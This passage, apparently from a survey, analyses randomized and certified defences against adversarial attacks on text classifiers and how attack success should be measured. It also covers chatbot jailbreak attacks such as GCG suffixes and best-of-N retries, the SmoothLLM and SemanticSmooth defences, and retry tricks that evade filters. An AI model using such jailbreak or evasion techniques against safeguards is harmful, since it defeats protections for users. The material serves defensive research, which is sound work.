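Internal noise does more harm when a model has to write text than when it chooses a class. Shen and colleagues tested T5, a model that can translate, and measured BLEU, a score for how closely one text's wording matches another's. They compared each translation with the undefended model's translation of the unaltered text. For English to French, dynamic attention lowered the score on ordinary texts from 1.00 to 0.82, and dropout lowered it to 0.62. On texts altered by TextFooler, dynamic attention raised the score from 0.48 to 0.52, and dropout lowered it to 0.39. The drop in BLEU is larger than the drop in quality, because an equally good translation in different words loses points.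 Even so, dynamic attention's gain of 0.04 on attacked texts is small compared with its loss of 0.18 on ordinary ones.

### What a higher query count shows

Dynamic attention made TextFooler use 72% more queries on Amazon reviews, yet the attack succeeded more often. Ranking the words took no more queries than before, so the attack used the extra queries to try replacements. The noise made it waste replacements, but it had enough words and substitutes to succeed anyway.

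The average number of queries can also rise without any attack taking longer. Successful attacks stop early, so if the average includes failures, a defence that causes more failures will raise it. On IMDB, TextFooler failed on 12.8% of the reviews that undefended BERT had classified correctly, and on 52.7% of those classified correctly with AdvFooler. Suppose successful attacks took at least 200 queries on average, about the number needed to rank the words in a long review, and that neither successful nor failed attacks became longer. The average could then have risen from 439 to at most about 1,200. It actually rose to 2,759, so attacks must also have become longer. With dynamic attention, failures became less common, so the whole increase must have come from longer attacks.

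Conversely, a defence can lower an attack's success rate without greatly increasing the number of queries it needs. AdvFooler cut MAYA's success rate from 94.8% to 77.5%, while MAYA's average query count rose only from 173 to 199.

Forcing an attacker to make more queries protects a model only if something limits the number of queries. The benchmark's query budget is about 10,000 for a long review, well above the average of 2,759 queries that attacks on AdvFooler used on IMDB. A service that allowed only 500 queries per text would benefit much more from the same noise. Shen and colleagues also point to systems that detect attackers by looking for long series of nearly identical inputs. A longer attack gives such a system more to detect, although they did not test dynamic attention in combination with a detection system.

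### Removing the noise again

A later defence adds noise to the hidden representation and then trains an extra layer to take it out. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, borrow this idea from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. BERT processes the text once and produces its final hidden vectors, h. DiffuseDef makes ten noisy copies,

h′ = √(1 − β_1) h + √β_1 ε, with β_1 = 0.0001,

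so the initial noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01 in each component. Over five steps, the trained layer predicts the noise in each copy and subtracts part of it, with a little fresh noise added along the way. The classifier then uses the average of the ten results.

The table shows accuracy under TextFooler, with the number of queries in brackets. FreeLB++ is a variant of the adversarial training described above, and DiffuseDef starts from the model trained with FreeLB++. In the question task, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

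| Texts | BERT, no defence | FreeLB++ | FreeLB++ with DiffuseDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 10.2% (348) | 54.7% (426) | 84.5% (877) |
| IMDB | 7.7% (540) | 44.2% (784) | 82.1% (3,174) |
| Questions and answers | 21.5% (195) | 45.6% (253) | 66.7% (485) |

Clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of FreeLB++ on all three. These scores are far above AdvFooler's, but the two sets of experiments are hard to compare. Both reportedly follow the same benchmark rules, yet undefended BERT scored 10.2% under TextFooler on AG News in one and 36.8% in the other.

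Li and colleagues say that randomness in the hidden vectors makes vulnerable words harder to find, but their own tests with parts of the defence removed suggest that it plays a minor role. On AG News, adding noise and averaging ten copies without the trained layer scored 57.1%, only 2.4 points above FreeLB++. Using the trained layer on a single copy scored 64.2%, and the full defence, which uses both the layer and averaging, scored 84.5%. If unpredictability were the main protection, averaging should have weakened the defence, but it added 20 points.

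The trained layer and the averaging probably change how the model responds on average, which is harder for an attacker to remove than noise. Li and colleagues found that fewer texts had a single very important word when the model used DiffuseDef, and that DiffuseDef reduced the distance between the hidden vectors of original and adversarial texts by 15%. The smaller distance is some evidence of real stability. Low importance scores alone would be weak evidence, because the overconfident DDi-AT model had them too.

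DiffuseDef also helped against two attacks that use the model's gradients. On IMDB, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 50.3% against T-PGD and from 3.4% to 28.2% against SemAttack. Li and colleagues did not test an attack that averages repeated queries. As of June 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed had found no published attack designed to work through DiffuseDef's denoising steps.

The defence needs much more computation than AdvFooler. Classifying one text takes 267 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 46 billion for BERT alone and 459 billion for a vote over ten full copies. With one denoising step instead of five, the defence takes 96 billion. One step may be enough, because with ten copies the number of steps made little difference to accuracy under attack.

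## Voting over many random copies

If a defence classifies only one random copy of each text, an attacker can keep submitting variants until one is misclassified. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of the random copies of a review right. An attacker who submits 40 variants, each about as easy to classify, has a 98.5% chance of getting at least one wrong label. If the defence takes a vote among 100 random copies of each text, the chance of a wrong majority is below one in a trillion.

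Voting also removes most of the noise from the scores. In this example, the share of 100 copies that vote for the correct class has a standard deviation of only 0.03. If deleting one word lowers that share by 0.1 more than deleting another, noise would swap their ranks about 1% of the time, so the attacker can again rank the words reliably. If the model still resists the attack, either the votes are so one-sided that the scores hardly move, or the main reason must be that few of the permitted changes can flip the majority.

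Hoang and colleagues ran SAFER and RanMASK without the usual training and vote, and the results show how much the two defences depend on these steps. The table compares those results with those of the complete defences and adds results on IMDB. It gives the range of accuracy under TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack.

| Texts | Defence | One copy, ordinary BERT | Special training and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
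| AG News | None | 35.2–46.5% | – |
| AG News | SAFER | 37.5–43.8% | 43.3–51.4% |
| AG News | RanMASK | 0% | 52.5–61.1% |
| IMDB | None | 8.9–11.9% | – |
| IMDB | SAFER | 18.5–28.2% | 43.1–50.5% |
| IMDB | RanMASK | 15.6–19.5% | 31.0–35.8% |

On AG News, one masked copy did far worse than no defence, so more noise does not always give more protection. An ordinary BERT that sees only a tenth of the words probably makes many mistakes even before the attack changes anything. On IMDB, single copies helped a little. RanMASK's developers hide only 30% of the words in those reviews, and if Hoang and colleagues did the same, BERT still saw most of each review. The test removes the training and the vote together, so it can't separate their effects.

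### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gives every word a list of up to 100 related words. During training, it replaces each word with a random draw from that word's list, so the classifier learns to classify such texts. To classify a new text, it makes many random copies in the same way, classifies each one and returns the most common prediction.

The certificate depends on how much the lists overlap. When an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the defence draws from the synonym's list instead of the original word's. If the two lists share 90 of their 100 words, 90% of the draws can be matched one for one. With three such replacements, 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the copies can be matched, so at most 27% of the votes can change. In general, no class's share of the vote can move by more than

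q = 1 − q_1 × q_2 × … × q_R,

where R is the number of words the attacker may change and q_i is the smallest overlap between the list of the i-th changed word and that of any of its synonyms. In the worst case the winner loses q and the runner-up gains q, so the winner's lead must exceed 2q. With two classes, the winning share must exceed 0.5 + q, or 0.77 in this example.

Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word in the text. If all the overlaps were 0.9, the certificate would fail after seven changes, because q would be above one half. But they build the lists from clusters of words connected by chains of synonyms, and every word in a cluster of 100 words or fewer gets the whole cluster as its list. Swapping any number of these words for others in the same cluster doesn't change the distribution of random copies, so the attacker gains nothing.

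The length of the lists therefore matters a lot. Ye and colleagues varied it using a small convolutional network on IMDB. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly and has a certificate for.

| Maximum list length | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Longer lists include more whole clusters, which narrows the gap between the two columns, but they also replace words with less similar ones. With BERT and lists of up to 100 words, certified accuracy reached 87.35%. On Amazon reviews with five possible ratings, the convolutional network reached only 24.92%, though this was higher than the 14.00% for the best earlier certified method in the comparison.

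Ye and colleagues conclude that BERT's accuracy under attack must be at least 87.35%. This holds only for an attacker who stays within their synonym table. TextFooler, which has no obligation to use the defender's table, cut SAFER's accuracy on IMDB to 50.5% in Hoang and colleagues' tests. (Differences in training and in the number of copies may also explain part of the gap.)

### Random masks

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, wanted a certificate that did not depend on a list of synonyms. Their defence, RanMASK, hides a fixed share of randomly chosen words in each copy and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. They train the classifier on texts with the same share of words hidden. BERT suits this method because it was originally trained largely to guess hidden words.

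The certificate starts from the fact that a changed word can't affect a copy in which the mask hides it. Suppose a text has h words, each copy keeps k of them, and the attacker has changed d words. The chance that a random mask hides every changed word is

C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Take a text of 40 words in which each copy keeps 4 and the attacker has changed 2. The mask hides the first changed word with probability 36/40 and then the second with probability 35/39, so it hides both with probability 0.81.

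In those cases the masked copies of the altered and original texts are identical, so the classifier gives the same answer for both. The attacker can influence only the other 19% of copies. If all of them switch from the correct class to another, the correct class's share of the vote falls by 0.19. The prediction is therefore safe if that share exceeds 0.5 + 0.19 = 0.69 on the original text.

The table extends the example to other numbers of changed words. Its last column uses a less cautious calculation by Zeng and colleagues.

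| Changed words | Chance the mask hides them all | Share needed, simplest bound | Share needed, Zeng and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.45 | impossible | impossible |

The simplest bound assumes that every copy showing a changed word had voted for the correct class, which is usually too pessimistic. Zeng and colleagues multiply the possible loss by β, the share of those copies that did vote for it. But β depends on which words the attacker changes, which the defender doesn't know. They found that β, averaged over random choices of words, was close to the overall winning share, so they used that share instead. An attacker can pick words for which β is higher than average, so only the simplest bound gives a proof. If the winning share in the two-word example is 0.65,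 the estimate certifies the text but the simplest bound does not, because it guarantees only 0.46 of the vote.

Zeng and colleagues report that RanMASK certifies more than half of AG News items against any change to five words, and more than half of SST-2 texts against any change to two. Both numbers are probably one too high, because their pseudocode tests one changed word, then two, and so on, and returns the first number that fails instead of the last that passes. They also list a one-word certificate for SST-2 with only 20% of the words hidden, but a changed word is then visible in 80% of the copies, so no value of β can guarantee a majority. Gietz and Kalita's one-word certificate for MaskPure, which hides 30% of the words, has the same problem.

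For a long text, the chance that a mask hides all d changed words is roughly the mask rate to the power d, and this chance must exceed one half. Masking 70% of the words therefore allows for one changed word, and masking 90% allows for up to six. RanMASK needs such high rates for its certificate, and it can use them only because it trains on masked texts and then takes a vote.

### What a certificate covers

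A valid certificate holds against every attacker who makes only the changes it covers, including one who knows the model's parameters, averages thousands of queries or has designed a new search for this defence. For RanMASK, the replacement words can be synonyms, misspellings or nonsense.

RanMASK guarantees nothing beyond the stated changes. The benchmark attacks may change up to 30% of an AG News item, or about 13 words, which is far more than RanMASK can certify. Zeng and colleagues also say that RanMASK has no certificate against deletions, because the defender can't know which words are missing or how many.

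A certificate can also cover changes that reverse a text's meaning. If it covers any single-word change to a review that says "I loved this film", it guarantees the same label for "I hated this film". A classifier can get such a certificate only if no single word decides its label, but in a short review one word often should decide it. This may explain why masking works better for classifying news topics than sentiment. Zeng and colleagues point out that if a text has only one positive word, a mask rate above 50% hides that word in most copies.

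Sampling is the other weak point. Nobody can classify every possible masked copy, so the defender estimates the winning share from a sample and subtracts a margin for error. Zeng and colleagues use 5,000 copies and 95% confidence, while Ye and colleagues use 5,000 copies and 99%. In the two-word example, establishing a true share above 0.69 at 95% confidence requires agreement among about 70.3% of 5,000 copies, or 78 of 100 copies. At that confidence level, a text that narrowly misses the threshold has up to a 5% chance of getting a certificate.

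The certificate also describes the majority vote over all possible copies, but a deployed model votes over a fresh random sample of them for each query, unless it fixes the random seed. Suppose there are two classes and 55% of all copies vote for the correct one. A vote among 100 sampled copies still picks the wrong class about 13% of the time. With 1,000 copies, the error rate falls below 0.1%.

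### The costs of voting

The loss of accuracy depends on the task and the mask rate. On AG News, RanMASK's clean accuracy was 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden, 91.1% with 90% hidden and 85.8% with 95% hidden. On SST-2, it was 92.4% with 30% hidden, 81.4% with 80% hidden and 49.6%, no better than guessing, with 90% hidden. On IMDB, RanMASK with 30% hidden was more accurate than the undefended RoBERTa, at about 93% compared with 91.5%, perhaps because masking stops the classifier from relying on irrelevant words.

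In Hoang and colleagues' measurements on IMDB, RanMASK took about 23 times as long as undefended BERT and was about as slow as SAFER. A certificate takes much more computation because it uses 5,000 copies, 50 times the 100 that Zeng and colleagues used in their attack tests. Attacks also add to the defender's computation. At 100 copies per query, an attacker who sends 500 queries makes the defence classify 50,000 copies.

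In their attack tests on SST-2, Zeng and colleagues used a mask rate of 30% to preserve clean accuracy, although this is too low for the certificate to guarantee anything. TextFooler reduced accuracy to 12.9%, compared with 5.4% with no defence. They raised this to 23.4% by using a language model to choose the masks, so that the defence more often hid words that were improbable in context, as an attacker's substitutes tend to be. However, the masks then depend on the submitted text, so the argument above no longer applies, because it requires the same random masks for the original and altered versions.

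### When votes hide the scores

Like MaskPure, a vote can also defend a model by leaving the attacker nothing to rank. Zeng and colleagues tested for this effect by returning either the vote shares or the average of the copies' logits. The table gives BERT's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, which reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 5.6%.

| Defence | Average logits | Vote shares |
|---|---|---|
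| SAFER | 26.1% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 13.2% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 47.3% | 51.9% |

Most of SAFER's apparent robustness disappeared when the attacker could see the average logits. RanMASK with 5% of the words hidden lost even more. It hides about two words of an average news item, so the copies are nearly identical and almost always get the same label. RanMASK with 90% hidden lost less than five points, which suggests that most of its gain over the undefended model comes from the smoothed decision. Its copies differ more and the votes are more divided, so an attacker can learn something even from the vote shares.

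A developer who looked only at vote shares would choose the 5% version of RanMASK, which doesn't certify robustness to any changes. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend average logits for research on whether a defence works, but accept that a deployed service may do better to return votes. Votes don't always give higher scores, since RanMASK scored 23.5% under TextFooler on IMDB with average logits and 18.0% with votes.

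### Insertions, deletions and reordering

An attacker can reorder, delete or insert words as well as replace them. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) offers certificates for all four kinds of change, using different noise for each. For substitutions, the defence replaces words at random but favours close synonyms. For reordering, it shuffles word positions. For deletions, it shuffles the text and blanks out random words, and for insertions it shuffles the text and adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors.

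With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the vote can't change as long as the attacker moves the word vectors by a total distance of less than

(σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is the winning share, p_B is the runner-up's share and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ used earlier. With σ = 1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the distance is 1.28. Such a number is hard to translate into words. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with BERT, a distance of 2 covers about 53% of random insertions drawn from a word's five nearest neighbours, but only 11% of those drawn from its 50 nearest. So the certificate for insertions protects mainly against words that resemble those already in the text. The certificate for deletions is easier to read, because it counts missing words.

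With BERT and the lowest noise level, certified accuracy was as follows. CISS is another voting defence for substitutions.

| Change | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution, SAFER | 92.0% | 86.4% |
| Substitution, CISS | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| Substitution, Text-CRS | 92.8% | 89.6% |
| Reordering, Text-CRS | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| Insertion, Text-CRS | 93.6% | 90.8% |
| Deletion, Text-CRS | 94.6% | 91.4% |

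These figures look close to ordinary clean accuracy, but they count certified changes of any size. As the required size grows, certified accuracy falls and then drops abruptly to zero. With the highest noise level on IMDB, CISS scored 84.0% and Text-CRS 78.8%, although Zhang and colleagues say that Text-CRS wins every comparison.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on adversarial examples from five attacks and report an average lead of 64 points over SAFER. They scored SAFER as 0% on four of the attacks because it has no certificate for them. When they count SAFER's correct answers on those four instead, the lead shrinks to 5.5 points. All the examples came from attacks on an undefended model, so this was a static test. Each certificate used 100,000 random copies per text, or 20,000 for the adversarial examples.

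Certificates without a vote avoid this drawback. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) calculate an upper limit on how strongly each output of a network can respond to each input, and add the sum of these limits to the training loss. If a substitution can't move the scores by more than the winning margin, the prediction is safe. They report 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDB, about 16.7 points more than an earlier method that tracks the range of possible values through the network. They derive the limits for three architectures, none of which is a transformer like BERT. They criticize other certified defences for assuming that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, but their own certificate also covers only words from a fixed set of near neighbours.

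### Voting on a chatbot's prompt

Chatbots usually refuse harmful requests, but an attacker may find a wording, called a jailbreak, that gets past the refusal. One attack, GCG, adds a string of apparently meaningless characters to the request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing 10% of the string's characters could cut the attack's success rate to below 1% on the models Vicuna and Llama 2.

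SmoothLLM makes N copies of the whole prompt and randomly changes a share of the characters in each. The chatbot answers every copy, and a separate check classifies each answer as harmful or harmless. If more than half are harmful, the defence returns one of the harmful answers at random. Otherwise it returns one of the harmless ones.

A defence that uses one altered copy is safe with probability α, the share of altered copies that get a harmless answer. With ten copies, it is safe when at least five answers are harmless, which happens 99.4% of the time for α = 0.8. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM lowered the success rates of four attacks, two of them almost to zero, with a modest loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The chatbot needs no retraining, but it has to write an answer for every copy instead of just one answer.

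Robey and colleagues also give a formula for the probability that SmoothLLM blocks an attack. It assumes what they call k-instability, meaning that an adversarial string works if fewer than k of its characters change and always fails if k or more do. RanMASK's bound needs no such assumption because it follows from counting masks. SmoothLLM's formula describes fragile strings like those GCG tends to find, but an attacker can look for strings that still work after more changes.

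Voting would then help the attacker. If 60% of the altered copies of a prompt still produced harmful answers, SmoothLLM would return a harmful answer 63% of the time with ten copies and 97% with 100. Robey and colleagues report that their defence resists an adaptive version of GCG, but that is only one way to search for a sturdy wording, and others might succeed.

A later defence, SemanticSmooth, rewords the prompt without changing its meaning, rather than corrupting its characters, and learns which kinds of rewording to use. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that, across three models and three attacks, it balanced robustness and performance on ordinary prompts better than the other defences tested. Rewording can remove a meaningless string, but some attacks may survive it, as the planted search texts did after being optimized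 against several paraphrases.

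## When an attack on a changing model counts as successful

A randomized model can classify the same text correctly on one query and wrongly on the next. Suppose a filter lets a spam message through 30% of the time. Whether the spammer has beaten the filter depends on how often they can send the message and how much they gain if it gets through once.

### Four definitions

Tests of randomized defences use at least four definitions of success, and each suits a different attacker.

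- One error during the search. The attack succeeds as soon as any altered text gets the wrong label. This suits a spammer who sends every variant to a real inbox, so that each query is already a live attempt.
- One error on a fresh query. The attacker searches first, then submits the finished text once, and the model draws new random numbers. Someone who practises on a fraud filter before filing a single false claim is in this position.
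- Errors on a majority of fresh queries. This suits someone who needs a dependable text, perhaps to sell as a template.
- At least one error in N tries. This suits someone who can send the same text from many accounts and needs it to get through only once.

If the model has probability p of classifying a finished text correctly on each independent try, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. For p = 0.9 and ten tries, that is about 35%. The table shows how the last three definitions treat the same text.

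| Chance of an error on one fresh query | Majority of five wrong | At least one wrong in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 40% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 65% |
| 30% | 16% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, set out the fresh-query definition as a game for image classifiers. The attacker may query the classifier freely, but then submits one altered image for each original. The score is the share of submissions that get a wrong label. They argue that a fixed "set of adversarial examples" no longer makes sense, because an image may fool the classifier under some random draws and not others. They allow one submission per original because changing a few more pixels of a successful image would probably produce another success, and the attacker should get credit only once.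 The game therefore deliberately excludes the risk from retries.

### Errors that happen by luck

An attack that stops at the first error can stop at a text that the model almost always classifies correctly. If a search tests 300 altered texts and each has a 1% chance of a random error, the probability of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

The same thing can happen with an unaltered input. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) points out that its randomized image classifier, which may also decline to answer, would eventually reject an ordinary image submitted often enough. In tests that run several attacks on one image, the paper therefore uses the same set of noise vectors throughout each attack.

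Even small error rates matter in a long search. TextFooler used an average of 701 queries per news item against AdvFooler, the defence that adds noise to hidden vectors. About 45 of those would have been spent ranking words, leaving roughly 650 altered texts. With a 1% chance of error on each, fewer than one item in 600 would have got through the search without an error. AdvFooler classified half of them correctly, so the typical chance must have been much lower. But a chance of only 0.1% would produce an error on about 48% of items. Hoang and colleagues describe no recheck of the finished texts in this test, so some of TextFooler's successes may have been luck.

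Shen and colleagues did recheck, by submitting the texts that had fooled each defended model to the same model again with new random draws. The table gives their results for TextFooler against fine-tuned BERT. The last column is the product of the two before it: the share of texts the model initially classified correctly for which the attack found an altered version that fooled the model again when resubmitted.

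| Texts | Defence | Error during the search | Of these, wrong again | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | None | 47.5% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Amazon reviews | Dynamic attention | 52.9% | 24.8% | 13.1% |
| Amazon reviews | Dropout | 45.2% | 26.3% | 11.9% |
| Amazon reviews | Both | 50.9% | 12.9% | 6.6% |
| Tweets | None | 41.7% | 100% | 41.7% |
| Tweets | Dynamic attention | 45.3% | 61.4% | 27.8% |
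| Enron e-mails | None | 44.0% | 100% | 44.0% |
| Enron e-mails | Dynamic attention | 16.0% | 23.9% | 3.8% |

Dynamic attention masks a varying number of the words that receive the most attention. On Amazon reviews and tweets, it looked worse than no defence when any error during the search counted as a successful attack. It looked much better when the error had to recur. An attacker who practises in private and then has only one real attempt would much rather face the defended model.

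The last column probably understates what a careful attacker could do, because TextFooler stopped at the model's first error. An attacker could submit each apparent success a few more times and resume the search if the model classified it correctly. This would take few extra queries, since only apparent successes need checking.

Texts that had fooled the undefended model were more likely to fool the defended model than texts that had already fooled it during an attack. On Amazon reviews, 33.5% of TextFooler's examples from the undefended BERT fooled dynamic attention on a single submission, compared with 24.8% of the examples from dynamic attention itself. For dropout, the figures were 46.6% and 26.3%. This is probably because some texts fooled the defended model only by chance, which can't happen with the undefended model because it gives the same answer every time.

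### Submitting the same text ten times

Shen and colleagues also submitted each example from the undefended model to the defended model ten times, and counted it as successful if the defended model misclassified it at least once.

| Texts | Defence | One try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Dynamic attention | 33.5% | 47.5% |
| Amazon reviews | Dropout | 46.6% | 93.2% |
| Amazon reviews | Both | 31.7% | 55.7% |
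| Tweets | Dynamic attention | 62.7% | 81.5% |
| Tweets | Dropout | 69.6% | 99.0% |
| Enron e-mails | Dynamic attention | 37.8% | 59.5% |
| Enron e-mails | Dropout | 39.2% | 68.2% |

These are shares of the examples that had already fooled the undefended model. On Amazon reviews, TextFooler had found such examples for 47.5% of the initially correct texts. Ten tries against dropout therefore succeeded on about 44% of all initially correct texts, so dropout gave almost no protection. Ten tries against dynamic attention succeeded on about 23%.

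The formula p^N would have predicted a much worse result for dynamic attention. With its average p of 0.665 on these examples, only 1.7% of them would have failed all ten times, but 52.5% did. The formula applies to one text with a known p, whereas here some examples fooled dynamic attention nearly every time and others hardly ever. Those that worked at least once must have worked on about seven tries in ten on average (33.5 ÷ 47.5), compared with five in ten for dropout.

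Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this variation by assuming that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They estimate the curve from a small number of tries and use it to predict the success rate after many. Fitting such a curve to the two Amazon figures for dynamic attention gives a success rate of about 58% after 100 tries, but two figures are too few to test whether the curve is right.

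Feng and colleagues work on chatbots, where retries matter because the model usually draws each answer at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) put 50 harmful requests to a language model 100 times each, without changing the wording. On manual inspection, about 42% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. (The three automatic judges put the figure at 50%, 80% and 100%, so the definition of a harmful answer mattered too.)

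Mixing definitions can also make one attack look better than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for GCG. The new method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while GCG had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

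In their own tests on Llama 2, the success rate for single answers stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where the choice of words is most random. But the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. Many requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one, which barely changes the average for single answers but greatly raises the chance of a success somewhere in 49 tries. Two defences with the same single-try success rate can therefore differ greatly in how well they withstand an attacker who keeps trying.

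### The majority of five

Hoang and colleagues used the majority definition when they tested AdvFooler against a label-only attack. The attack starts with a heavily altered text that already gets the wrong label, moves it back towards the original, and keeps the last version before the label becomes correct again. With a noisy model, a chance error can make the attack move the text too far back and keep a version that usually gets the right label. To exclude such texts, they ran each finished text through the model five times and used the most common prediction.

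The last column below follows from the other two by the formula linking clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and success rate.

| Noise scale | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Implied clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58.3% | 38.1% | 94.2% |
| 0.7 | 78.8% | 15.4% | 93.1% |
| 0.9 | 83.3% | 9.5% | 92.0% |
| 1.1 | 85.7% | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The two larger noise scales seem to have lowered clean accuracy by two to three points, more than the 1% that Hoang and colleagues allow in their main tests.

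The majority rule favours the defence when the attack produces texts that fool the model less than half the time. A text with a 40% chance of fooling the model on each try has only a 32% chance of fooling it in most of five tries, but a 92% chance of fooling it at least once. This attack is especially likely to produce such texts because it stops at the boundary between two labels. The rule doesn't change the result for the undefended model, because its five answers are always the same.

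Hoang and colleagues were right to exclude lucky errors, but a single fresh query would have done that without lowering a 40% chance to 32%. Their figures are reasonable evidence that the attack rarely found texts that fooled the model reliably. The figures don't show how often its texts would fool the model if the attacker could resend them.

The same rule was applied to HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients. Under this attack, AdvFooler's accuracy was 60.8% on AG News and 84.4% on IMDB, compared with 37.7% and 59.3% for the undefended BERT.

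### The case for fixing the random numbers

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that designers should avoid randomness where they can. They consider an attacker, or a group of attackers, who needs only one error and can submit the same input repeatedly with little effort or risk. They call the advantage this attacker gains from randomness the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker does not need to see the model's scores or search for a better input.

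Suppose a randomized model classifies each of 1,000 images correctly 90% of the time. It gets about 900 right on the first try, but after ten tries on each image, only about 350 have never produced an error. Fixing the random seed avoids this, because the defence then uses the same noise for every query. The model still gets about 900 right, and they are the same 900 every time.

On average over possible seeds, p^N cannot exceed the fixed version's accuracy on the same image. Lucas and colleagues state that this is always true, but it can fail for a single image, because an unlucky fixed draw may misclassify an image that the randomized model usually gets right, and will then do so every time.

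They tested the argument on a voting defence for CIFAR-10 images. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, grouped the results into votes of different sizes, and calculated how often each image would get a wrong majority. Repeated tries reduced the randomized version's accuracy below the fixed version's at every vote size, including the 100 copies that the defence's developers had used. No attack had altered the images, so these errors came from the noise.

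Next they asked whether fixing the noise makes a defence easier to attack. They ran gradient-based attacks on three image defences, each in a random and a fixed version. For the voting defence, the two versions were about equally robust once the vote included five or more copies. The two versions also had nearly identical robustness for a defence that adds noise and then shifts the image towards what a trained model scores as typical.

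The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model. DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 88% in the original version and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and rotating among three restored the original level. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing the noise, not from its unpredictability.

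An attacker who knows both patterns could look for an image that beats both, so alternating between the two patterns adds very little real uncertainty. It still recovered 16 of the 21 lost points, probably because the change from one query to the next disrupted the attack.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence for this explanation in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. They tested a version of DiffPure that uses random noise both at the start and during denoising. It lost most of its robustness when the attacker knew every random value the defence would use, but kept much of it when the attacker knew only the starting noise. This difference may explain the 67%, because Lucas and colleagues describe fixing only the starting noise and treat it as DiffPure's sole random component. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*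 (2025) cites an accuracy of 16.8% for diffusion models in a deterministic test of this kind, and says that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in such evaluations.

Fixing the seed can also invalidate a voting defence's certificate. The certificate depends on a fresh random sample of copies, so it no longer holds when an attacker can learn which copies the model uses and optimize against them. In Lucas and colleagues' tests, knowing the copies gave the attacker no noticeable advantage, but these tests don't prove that it never would.

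Their recommendation applies to attackers who have the model's parameters, and they accept that randomness can help against query-based attacks. If a text defence classifies one random copy, fixing the seed would give a score-based attack the consistent answers it needs. Back translation, which was apparently not random, did not make BERT any more accurate under TextFooler. When a defence votes over 100 copies, the scores are already steady, so fixing the seed would weaken the defence only slightly.

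### Limiting retries

A defender can reply that any real service can limit retries. If p = 0.9, a limit of three tries leaves the model a 73% chance of getting all of them right, compared with 35% for ten. A system that looks for long series of similar queries might also detect retries.

The service can easily block exact repeats by storing its first answer to each text and returning it whenever the same text arrives again. This makes the model deterministic for repeated texts but keeps the noise for new ones. But the attacker can get a new random draw by changing a comma or an unimportant word. To stop this, the service has to recognise near-copies, even when they come from different accounts.

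A service that can reliably limit queries on near-copies of a text hardly needs the noise to stop a search. TextFooler used 317 queries per news item against undefended BERT, nearly all on near-copies of the same text, so a limit of ten would end the attack before it had ranked the words. The limit is more useful against examples that the attacker prepared on another model. Ten tries against dropout doubled the success rate of these examples, and allowing only one would prevent that increase.

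Limits on each text don't protect against an attacker who has many different texts. If a fraudster has seven unrelated messages, each with a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one gets through is 52%.

Voting reduces the risk from retries without the defence having to recognise them, but only for texts that aren't close to a tie. If 55% of all random copies get the correct label, a vote among 25 copies is right only about 69% of the time, and the chance that ten votes in a row are all right is below 3%. With 1,000 copies per vote, that chance rises to more than 99%.

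Repeated queries can also help the defender. A moderation system might recheck a post every day and remove it the first time the model labels it harmful. A harmful post then stays up only if the model mislabels it every time, so one that is mislabelled on 90% of checks has only a 35% chance of surviving ten. But a harmless post with a 1% chance of a wrong label on each check has almost a 10% chance of removal over the same ten days.

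## Attacks that adapt to the randomness

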